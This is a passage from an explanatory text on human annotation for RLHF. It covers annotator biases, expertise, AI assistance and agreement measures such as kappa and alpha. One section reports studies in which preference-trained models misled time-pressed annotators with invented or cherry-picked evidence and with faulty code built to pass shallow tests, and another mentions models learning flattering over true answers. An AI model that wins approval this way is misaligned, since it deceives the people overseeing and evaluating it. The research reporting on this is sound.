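If annotators compare attempts on a different basis than a developer assumes, the developer can change the assumption or try to change how annotators compare them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same kind of delivery game.

One experiment displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. Another taught people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose. A third repeated this training in the delivery game, then asked people to label a game about a spaceship. A final experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the question was which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret, it was which path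 reflected better decision-making.

They also tried new questions in a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random place. They distinguished regret from the change in expected return, which includes how well placed the van ended up, even by luck. To encourage people to judge by the change in expected return, they asked which path people would prefer to start with.

| Change | Intended basis for labels | People (changed group / control) | Did labels move as intended? | Did the learned reward improve? |
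|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
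| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

The on-screen numbers had a clear effect, but a developer could not normally provide them, because calculating them requires knowing the reward that the labels are supposed to reveal. Training is more practical, though learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game seems to have exhausted people. Those trained to use regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained to use partial return. Their labels also had less room to shift towards regret, because even untrained people's labels fitted regret better than the labels of people trained on partial return fitted partial return.

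Rewording the question takes little effort, but it had small and sometimes unexpected effects. In the tunnel game, asking which path people would prefer to start with unintentionally moved the labels significantly towards regret. The groups had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests compared individual labels, many of which came from the same person. The right-hand column of the table is based on the researchers' reading of performance curves, not a formal test. The smaller effects are therefore uncertain.

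Successfully changing what annotators respond to does not necessarily make their labels better evidence of suboptimality. Someone who learns to add up the points on screen will give labels that fit a partial-return reward model, but she will also prefer the car that is about to hit the wall. In the same-game experiment, labels from people trained this way fitted partial return more closely but produced a worse reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse reward to the information missing from partial-return labels.

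### Influences unrelated to quality

Annotators also respond to things that carry no information about the attempt. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020) showed 48 people simulations of a human coach teaching a robot to box, row, swim and throw a frisbee. They asked the participants to imagine having a team of four robots preparing for an Olympic event.

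In one version the robot stood still. In others it looked at the coach's most unpredictable joint, copied the coach's movements about a second later, or did both. The coach's movements came from the same set of recordings throughout, the researchers varied which sport went with which behaviour, and the robot could not learn anything in any version.

On a seven-point scale, people rated the demonstrations' appropriateness 3.35 on average when the robot stood still and 5.93 when it both watched and copied. When it only watched, the average was 4.48, not significantly higher than when it stood still. Ratings of the robot's ability to learn rose even more, from 2.10 to 5.63.

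Raters judged one demonstration at a time on how well it suited the robot. On the belief-based account, it was reasonable to rate a demonstration higher for a more capable robot, but a mistake to infer ability from the robot's lively manner. Since the coaches performed equally well, a developer who used these ratings to decide which recordings to keep would be selecting for the robot's behaviour during filming.

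Researchers have studied length more than any other influence on text comparisons. It gave Stiennon and colleagues' models part of their lead over human writers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the chosen responses in preference data were consistently but modestly longer than the rejected ones. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that annotators favoured the longer response when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. The size of the effect also varies between languages and questions. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models that act as judges, reports that human annotators preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, where they chose the longer one in 85.6% of comparisons of relevance.

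A preference for longer responses is not always a bias, because a longer answer may contain an explanation or evidence that the shorter one lacks. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that users sometimes ask for more detail. A researcher can isolate the effect of length by varying it while keeping quality fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models this way by making correct answers to school mathematics problems much wordier. The same design would work with people. In preference data, the share of comparisons in which people chose the longer response does not isolate the effect of length, because some of those responses were probably better.

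Confident wording also affects people, although most of the evidence concerns trust in a single answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers added expressions of doubt to only those AI statements they knew were wrong, and people's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%. When the system chose which statements to hedge, it also hedged some correct ones, and people became less likely to believe those too. This suggests people were responding to the tone without being able to check the facts.

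The wording of the doubt also matters. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in a model's answers and made their own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges did not significantly affect their confidence in the model's answers. If annotators react the same way when comparing answers, they will tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and perhaps to a hedged correct one. Researchers could test this directly by showing people two answers with the same content but different degrees of confidence and recording which they pick.

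The order of the two responses seems to have little effect on people's verdicts. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, repeated a random 10% of comparisons with the responses swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. *Cheems* found no significant preference for either position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Order has a larger effect on many language models that act as judges. The model judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first response on every criterion and gave the same verdict after a swap less than two-thirds of the time.

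### Random error and shared bias

A tired annotator who clicks the wrong button is as likely to help a long answer as a short one. An annotator who likes long answers makes mistakes in one direction, and if her colleagues like them too, they will make the same mistakes. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) simulates labels by combining each text's hidden score with random noise and a separate annotator bias. With length as the bias, a simple version is

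P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(q_A − q_B) + b(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)]))

where q is the quality of a response, ℓ is its length and b is the extra appeal of each additional word. Random error keeps P away from 0 and 1, even when b is zero. A positive b moves every comparison towards the longer response.

Adding annotators reduces the effect of random error, but it makes a majority vote less accurate when a shared bias leads each annotator to be wrong more often than right. Suppose annotators independently compare two summaries, and the shorter one is better. If random error makes each annotator wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote of five will be wrong about 16% of the time and a vote of 25 about 2%. If they instead all like long summaries so much that each picks the worse one 60% of the time, a vote of five will be wrong about 68% of the time and a vote of 25 about 85%.

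Annotators can also agree because they share a mistaken belief. If a company shows all its annotators the same unrepresentative video of a car crashing, they may agree that the car should never overtake. Their agreement would come from the video and would be weak evidence about the car.

A reward model trained on biased labels learns the bias as part of quality. In the formula above, a response's score becomes q + bℓ, and the labels alone are not enough to separate the two terms. A policy trained to raise that score can then do so by writing longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the original labels. It also cites a study in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, and the model trained on those preferences sometimes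 favoured flattering answers over true ones.

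## Choosing annotators with enough expertise

A majority vote can't correct an error that none of the voters can see. Suppose a language model writes a program to merge two customer lists, and the program deletes a customer whenever two share a name. An annotator who can't read code has no way of noticing. A programmer with five minutes will probably try a few made-up names and approve the program. A programmer with an hour may find the fault, but then give full marks to a corrected version because she doesn't know of a method that runs a hundred times faster.

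Annotators may lack the knowledge to see an error, the time to look for it, or the skill to think of a better attempt. More time would help a hurried programmer but not someone who can't read code.

### Knowledge, time and imagination

On technical subjects, many annotators now know less than the systems they judge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to answer questions from nine datasets. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, individuals got 38.3% right. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy only to 44.3%, presumably because few people had relevant knowledge to pool. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, got 68.2%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 96% for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

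A clear explanation may teach an annotator enough to judge an answer she could not have given herself. But a clear explanation can also be wrong, and she would need some knowledge of the subject to notice the error.

Annotators need enough time even when the subject requires no specialist knowledge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 experienced readers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each reader saw a long passage, a question about it, two possible answers and a language model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about fifteen minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Even before the model was trained on human feedback, the readers were wrong 41% to 43% of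 the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the questions were answerable, since the dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

Wen and colleagues also gave ten computer science or electronic engineering students ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The students were wrong 31.3% of the time. They could write their own tests, but in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple ones per program, while the benchmark used about 34.

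Software can sometimes do the checking instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, describes checking written mathematical proofs as extremely labour-intensive. A proof in the programming language Lean can be checked automatically, which saves time, but making sure the problem has been translated into Lean correctly requires a different kind of expertise. Epoch AI had an AI system translate 18 of a set of 68 conjectures and warned that errors may remain, because its own staff are not Lean experts.

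A lack of imagination is harder to measure, because an annotator who can't think of a better attempt won't report that anything is missing. Developers often deal with this by giving annotators a standard that someone else prepared, such as a professional's finished work or a list of criteria. Their judgments then depend on how good that standard is.

### Annotators judging a model trained to win approval

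Wen and colleagues then trained their models on stand-ins for human approval. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on verdicts about this kind of question and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked programs. Annotators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

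| Task and reward | Annotators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up by 18.3 percentage points |

Training made the models barely more accurate, but annotators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs afterward. On the reading questions, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. On the programming tasks, they wrote faulty code that passed the annotators' tests and was harder to read.

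The students' verdicts on the programs correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) and with the two-test shortcut (0.59) than with whether the program worked (0.49). Some of their agreement may therefore have come from running the same kinds of simple tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and argue that flaws in the training setup may account for much of this effect. The reward models for the reading questions were not given the passage, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right. The model in training was given only the beginning of each passage, which they estimate was too little to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. It could therefore learn to write convincing arguments, but could rarely learn to answer correctly.

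They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and different prompts. Accuracy rose to about 70%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model no longer earned more reward while getting worse at the task. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the tests with human annotators, and they expect the flaws in the programming setup to explain less of the result there.

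Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward models because hurried annotators can't check long articles either. They add that popular training software often truncates long inputs.

Chandna and colleagues make a good case that the original experiment overstated how easily ordinary training produces misleading models. That dispute matters less for choosing annotators, because whatever made the later arguments so persuasive, people given three minutes approved more than two-fifths of the wrong answers before the training and about two-thirds after it.

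### How often specialists agree

A developer can hire people who know the subject and give them enough time. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this for 44 occupations in *GDPval*. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience contributed tasks based on their real work and a finished result for each. Other experts from the same occupation then ranked the models' results against the professional's without being told who had produced each one. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

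Suppose each comparison has one right verdict and each expert independently reaches it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which gives a p of about 0.82. Under these assumptions a single expert would be wrong nearly one time in five, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. The assumptions are probably too generous. Experts in the same field share training and habits, and in that case 71% agreement is compatible with more errors than this. They also considered style and layout as well as correctness, and on those there may be no single right verdict. The comparisons were not perfectly blind either, since Grok, a model from xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name.

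Physicians often disagree too. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025, they mark whether a chatbot's reply meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians and found at least one dissent in 22.5% of cases. Most cases had only two verdicts. Much of the agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of all verdicts were "met". Two physicians who ignored the replies and ticked "met" at random 77% of the time would agree in about 65% of cases.

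HealthBench reported lower agreement between physicians (55% to 75%), probably because its measure gave more weight to the rarer "not met" verdicts. Agreement between physicians and GPT-4.1, the language model used for grading, fell in the same range.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between the criteria being judged accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. When they dropped the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

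The 2.4% measures differences in leniency, so it doesn't show that all the physicians were equally good. A careful physician and a careless one who both tick "met" 77% of the time would look identical on this measure. The large case-specific share could also include cases where one physician knew the condition well and the other did not. Borgohain and Mariathas found no benefit when physicians judged cases in their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, so they could easily have missed a benefit.

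Missing information had a clearer effect. When a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as in cases with no uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medicine itself did not change the odds. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but a developer can fix it by completing the case before physicians see it, which is cheaper than hiring more physicians.

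Smaller studies from 2026 give similar or less certain results. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, describes an answer to a patient with diabetes, chest tightness and near-fainting. The physicians disagreed about whether the answer's general advice met criteria that required something specific, though they did not dispute that the answer was broadly relevant. More medical training would not settle this disagreement.

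*DischargeBench* (2026) tests AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions to patients. Two physicians rated the quality of the same 20 conversations. The correlation between their rankings could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.49, so we can't conclude from this sample that they agreed more than they would by chance.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses the tasks from *GDPval* with language models as judges. Any two of the three judges, each from a different company, gave the same verdict in 72% to 77% of comparisons. One judge matched human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), which is close to the 71% agreement between human experts in *GDPval*. With so few comparisons, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

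### Mistakes in expert reference answers

Many judgements rely on a reference that an expert prepared. If the reference is wrong, an annotator who follows it will mark a correct attempt as a failure, and careful annotators will do so more consistently than careless ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems, and that people would check them thoroughly. The references were supposed to be reliable because expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours.

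Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that a revision a month later addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. Among the 50 hardest, it corrected 12 and removed 7. The final share is higher than the AI-assisted review first flagged, perhaps because the revision also covered less serious errors. Errors in such problems are unusually hard to notice because few people can solve the problems, and the best reason to doubt an answer is that someone else has reached a different one.

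References can also be correct but mediocre, so matching a professional's work doesn't make an attempt optimal. In *GDPval*, experts judged 47.6% of the results from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the professional's.

### Whether AI assistance reduces errors

The FrontierMath review suggests that AI can point experts to mistakes they have overlooked, but most controlled experiments have tested AI assistance on non-specialists. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited through Prolific checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict and a confidence level. One of the ten groups of participants worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output.

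The assistant's verdict was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences on which it was least confident. When the verdict was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. So the evidence improved people's accuracy when the assistant was right and did not detectably reduce it when the assistant was wrong.

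People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the assistant was right, reaching 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Overall accuracy is

a × (accuracy when the assistant is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

where a is the assistant's own accuracy. With a at 0.605, a gain of about 15 percentage points on the first kind of sentence is cancelled by a loss of about 22 on the second. Jain and colleagues found no significant overall gain from showing the reasoning and verdict. They had warned people in several places that the assistant could mislead them, and the warnings did not prevent this.

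The same formula shows why assistance can look better than it is. Showing annotators the verdict of an assistant that is right 95% of the time would almost certainly raise their average accuracy, but many of the remaining errors would be the assistant's, repeated by everyone who saw them. In a later round, everyone saw only search results and quotations, without a verdict, and their mistakes varied enough for a majority vote to remove some of them. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the difficult sentences, and the majority was right on 84.5%.

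After several rounds of checking, people's unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the quotations no longer helped them significantly on the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. Accuracy here means agreement with labels from other, more careful human annotators, who may also have made mistakes.

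Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a wider range of tasks. They took 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the questions reserved for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. People gained mostly by accepting good suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were correct, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the suggestions were wrong.

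Breaking a question into smaller parts and asking people about the parts where the model was unsure raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages. It did not improve deception detection, perhaps because the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether a speaker was lying.

Written critiques may have the same limits. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 test of CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in other models' output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

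Specialists may be better at resisting an AI assistant's bad suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, cites evidence that non-experts are more likely to over-rely on AI because they are less able to judge whether it is right. If so, the annotators who most need the assistant's help are also the most likely to copy its mistakes. A sensible precaution is to have annotators record a verdict before they see the assistant's. Earlier studies cited by Jain and colleagues found that this can reduce over-reliance.

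### What each kind of annotator costs

Specialists need far more time per judgement than crowd workers, although the tasks they judge are also much longer. Jain and colleagues' unassisted crowd workers checked about 25 sentences an hour, while specialists in *GDPval* made one comparison an hour. At that pace, one specialist would need more than 30 years of full-time work to make the 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used for short summaries. The evaluation in *GDPval* used nine comparisons per task and required about 2,000 hours for each model.

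| Annotators | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Minutes per judgement; several people can judge each item | They miss errors outside common knowledge, and pooling their votes helps little |
| Trained generalists | Training and practice first, then low to moderate pay ($1.50 to $3 per three-minute reading judgement in the Wen experiment) | They miss errors that take longer to find than the time allowed, and may approve persuasive wrong answers |
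| Specialists | Scarce and expensive; over an hour for complex professional work | They disagree in roughly a quarter of cases, and may share their field's habits |
| Specialists with AI critiques | The specialist's time plus the AI system, with time to check each critique | They may adopt the assistant's mistakes; researchers have tested this less than help for non-specialists |

Training can be a good compromise if annotators can learn to spot the errors. Crowd workers who practised fact-checking became nearly as accurate as the AI system alone, which reached 87.7%. But Stiennon and colleagues' annotators still often disagreed with the researchers after training, and no short course would teach someone to judge a proof in research mathematics.

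*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that companies' technical reports often justify the choice of annotators only partly or not at all. An outsider may therefore know that a company used human preferences without knowing whether the annotators could have spotted the errors that matter.

### The expertise problem

A developer can use different kinds of annotators for different material. For example, a statistician may be the best judge of one half of a report and a lawyer the best judge of the other half. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) use the title phrase for the difficulty of learning from annotators who are reliable only on some questions. The system must choose which question to ask and which annotator to ask, without knowing in advance which questions each annotator can answer reliably.

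They extend the Bradley-Terry formula with a reliability β that depends on both the annotator and the pair:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

When β is zero, the annotator guesses, and when it is large, she almost always picks the better attempt. Suppose attempt A is better by one point. An annotator with a β of 3 picks A 95% of the time, while one with a β of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. If a company has four annotators, each with a β of 3 in a different field and 0.2 elsewhere, and assigns questions at random, they will pick the better attempt only 65% of the time. Sending each question to the right person would raise this to 95% without requiring more labels.

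Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea with four simulated annotators, each reliable in a different range of situations. The two tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. They compared choosing annotators at random with always choosing the most reliable one for each pair, and averaged the final reward over five training runs.

| Method | Balancing a pole | Walking |
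|---|---|---|
| Random annotator | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable annotator | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable annotator, similar pairs | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable annotator, pairs both similar and informative | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the right annotator more than tripled the reward for walking and nearly doubled it for balancing, although results for balancing varied a lot between runs. The last two rows show attempts to avoid pairs that no annotator could judge well, such as a legal document and a statistical one. Choosing pairs of similar trajectories reduced the reward for balancing, possibly because the system learned little from very similar trajectories. Adding a preference for pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed seemed to fix that.

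These results are an upper limit on what a real developer could expect, because the researchers gave the system each annotator's true reliability. A developer would have to estimate it from qualifications, test questions or the labels themselves. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) also found, in a simulated conference-recommendation task, that choosing which annotator to ask earned more reward than picking one at random. With random choice, the system tried all the options about equally often and typically failed to identify the best one.

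*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that many later methods use a simpler model of expertise, which gives each annotator a single reliability in every context. Such a model can learn to rate the statistician as more reliable than a careless colleague, but it would rate her just as reliable on contract law as on statistics.

An AI judge can be one of the annotators. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI system's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and asked people about the remaining 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. Accuracy rose from 87.7% with the AI system alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could see the search results and quotations. Practice may explain some of that last gain. The people who saw the quotations took part in a later round, and practised people without any help later brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

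This worked because the system's confidence predicted its accuracy well. When Xu and colleagues tried the same approach across their wider set of tasks, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so assigning every question perfectly would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in choosing which questions to send to people.

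## Measuring agreement between annotators

To send each question to the right person, a developer needs to know how accurate each annotator is. Even without an answer key, the developer can give two annotators the same pairs and count how often their choices match.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose Ana and Ben each compare the same 100 pairs of summaries.

| | Ben chose A | Ben chose B | Total |
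|---|---|---|---|
| Ana chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Ana chose B | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

They gave the same verdict on 45 + 28 = 73 pairs, so their raw agreement is 0.73. Some of those matches would have happened even if neither had read the summaries. If Ana picked A 60% of the time at random and Ben 57% of the time, they would both pick A in 0.60 × 0.57 = 0.342 of pairs and both pick B in 0.40 × 0.43 = 0.172. Their chance agreement is the sum, 0.514. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement they covered:

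κ = (0.73 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose Ana and Ben had both chosen A on 70 pairs and both chosen B on only 3, with the same 27 disagreements. Raw agreement would still be 0.73, but chance agreement would rise to 0.724 and kappa would fall to 0.02. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user's preferences, contains a real case. On one question its two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time but had a kappa of −0.010, because they gave the same answer to almost everything. On another they agreed 99.25% of the time and had a kappa of 0.985. The sample for the first question contained too few exceptions to show whether the annotators could recognise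 one, so the low kappa isn't evidence that they were careless.

Developers can mostly avoid this problem with preference labels by randomising which response appears as A. Each verdict is then about equally common, so chance agreement is about 0.5 and kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by language models, and collected three verdicts on each pair. Raw agreement was 71.4%. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.428, which matches twice 0.714 minus one.

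When annotators have more options, they match by chance less often. In *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, experts choosing among three verdicts agreed 71.7% of the time. That rate is almost the same as in the research reports, but Fleiss' kappa was higher, at 0.504.

*SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, offered annotators four options. All three annotators chose the same option in 39% of cases, compared with the 6% expected from uniform guessing. But people rarely use four options equally often. If they chose two of them 40% of the time each and the other two 10% each, all three would agree by chance in 13% of cases. Beating random labelling is also a low standard, since two annotators still gave different verdicts about 43% of the time.

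### Graded verdicts, many annotators and missing labels

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. If annotators can say that a response is slightly or much better, this wastes information. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. In the usual quadratic version, a developer puts the verdicts on a scale, such as −2 for "A is much better" to +2 for "B is much better", and squares the gap between the two annotators. "Much better" against "slightly better" for the same response costs 1, while "A is much better" against "B is much better" costs 16. Then

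κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap on the same pair) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

If the average squared gap is 2.0 and chance would produce 3.5, weighted kappa is 0.43.

The choice of agreement measure can change which annotation method looks better. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses, two students to each pair. The students compared the responses directly and, at another time, rated each response separately. They gave the same verdict (A, B or neither) 59% of the time in direct comparisons and 54% of the time when preferences were inferred from their ratings. But if "neither" counts as compatible with any verdict, agreement was higher for ratings (86%) than for direct comparisons (81%). Weighted kappa was nearly equal, at 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38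 for ratings.

Cohen's kappa covers exactly two annotators, and large projects rarely have the same two people label everything. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with gaps in the labels. *PsyAgent* (2026), a study of simulated characters, uses it for preferences between dialogues. It is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, given how common each label is. Ana and Ben disagreed on 27% of pairs. Their combined 200 labels include 117 As and 83 Bs, and two labels drawn at random from that pool differ 48.8% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.27/0.488 = 0.45, almost the same as kappa. An item with five labels contributes in the same way as an item with two, and an item with only one label drops out because there is nothing to compare it with.

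With alpha, the developer also chooses whether to treat labels as unordered names, ranks or numbers, and a poor choice can make good labels look unreliable. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate pairs of chatbot responses that they either read or heard. For the spoken responses, alpha was 0.315 on the numerical ratings but only 0.010 on the raw choices of A, tie or B. The researchers had varied which response came first, so two people who preferred the same response could enter opposite letters. *PsyAgent* avoided this problem by converting each letter back to the system that produced the response before computing alpha, which was 0.52.

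For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + annotator variance + remaining variance)

Annotator variance arises because some people are stricter than others, and the residual variance includes random error. If the item, annotator and residual variances are 100, 60 and 160, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 100/320, or 0.31.

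The right version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) depends on which annotators rated which items. In *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026), each annotator rated only 20 of 1,300 texts, so the paper mainly used a one-way version, which allows a different set of annotators for each item. A two-way version separates differences in annotators' strictness from other error, and suits designs in which annotators rate many of the same items.

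Differences in annotators' strictness matter if a developer uses the scores directly, for example to drop every demonstration below 3 out of 5, but not if the developer only checks which of two attempts the same person rated higher. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) found that raters of hearing consultations agreed more on rankings than on exact scores. The ICC for exact scores was 0.57, while correlations between pairs of raters ranged from about 0.57 to 0.92.

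Plain kappa suits two annotators who choose between unordered options, and weighted kappa suits two who give graded judgments. Alpha is safer with many annotators or missing labels, and the ICC is safer with numerical ratings. Alpha with ordered levels would suit the robot videos that Rana and colleagues had five crowd workers rate on a four-level scale.

### From agreement to accuracy

A developer usually cares less about whether annotators agree than about whether they are right. For the specialists, agreement of 71% implied an accuracy of about 82%, if every annotator errs independently and equally often on every pair. The same equation links any raw agreement a to the probability p that an annotator is right:

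a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and taking the answer above one half, gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 0.73 therefore implies that each annotator is right 84% of the time, and agreement of 0.63 implies 75.5%. If each annotator is right with probability p, a majority vote of three annotators is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). That probability is about 93% for the first group and 85% for the second.

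These figures are optimistic, because pairs are not all equally hard. Suppose every annotator gets the same 46% of pairs right and guesses on the rest. Two annotators would again agree 73% of the time, since 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73. But each would be right only 73% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be no more accurate, because the majority of three guesses is still right only half the time. If annotators err independently on each pair and never do worse than guessing, 73% agreement is compatible with any accuracy between 73% and 84%.

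Real data probably lie somewhere between these extremes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make more errors when two responses have similar scores, which it describes as more realistic than random errors. Broukhim and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. When a language model rated two responses very differently, a single person's rating picked the same winner as the full panel on 76% to 78% of prompts. When the model rated them about equally, this fell to 49% to 52%, no better than chance.

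In an older, more encouraging result from OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues found that a single annotator agreed with the researchers on 72% of summary comparisons, and the most common verdict of three annotators agreed with them on 77%. The second figure should have been 78% if annotators and researchers were equally accurate and all pairs equally hard, and 72% if all the disagreement came from pairs on which people were guessing. Most of the errors in this dataset therefore seem to have been the kind that a vote can remove, though the researchers' own judgments may also have been wrong.

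The formula needs adjusting for more than two options, because two annotators can then both be wrong and still disagree. *TripScore* gives the version for K options:

p = (1 + √((K − 1)(Ka − 1))) / K

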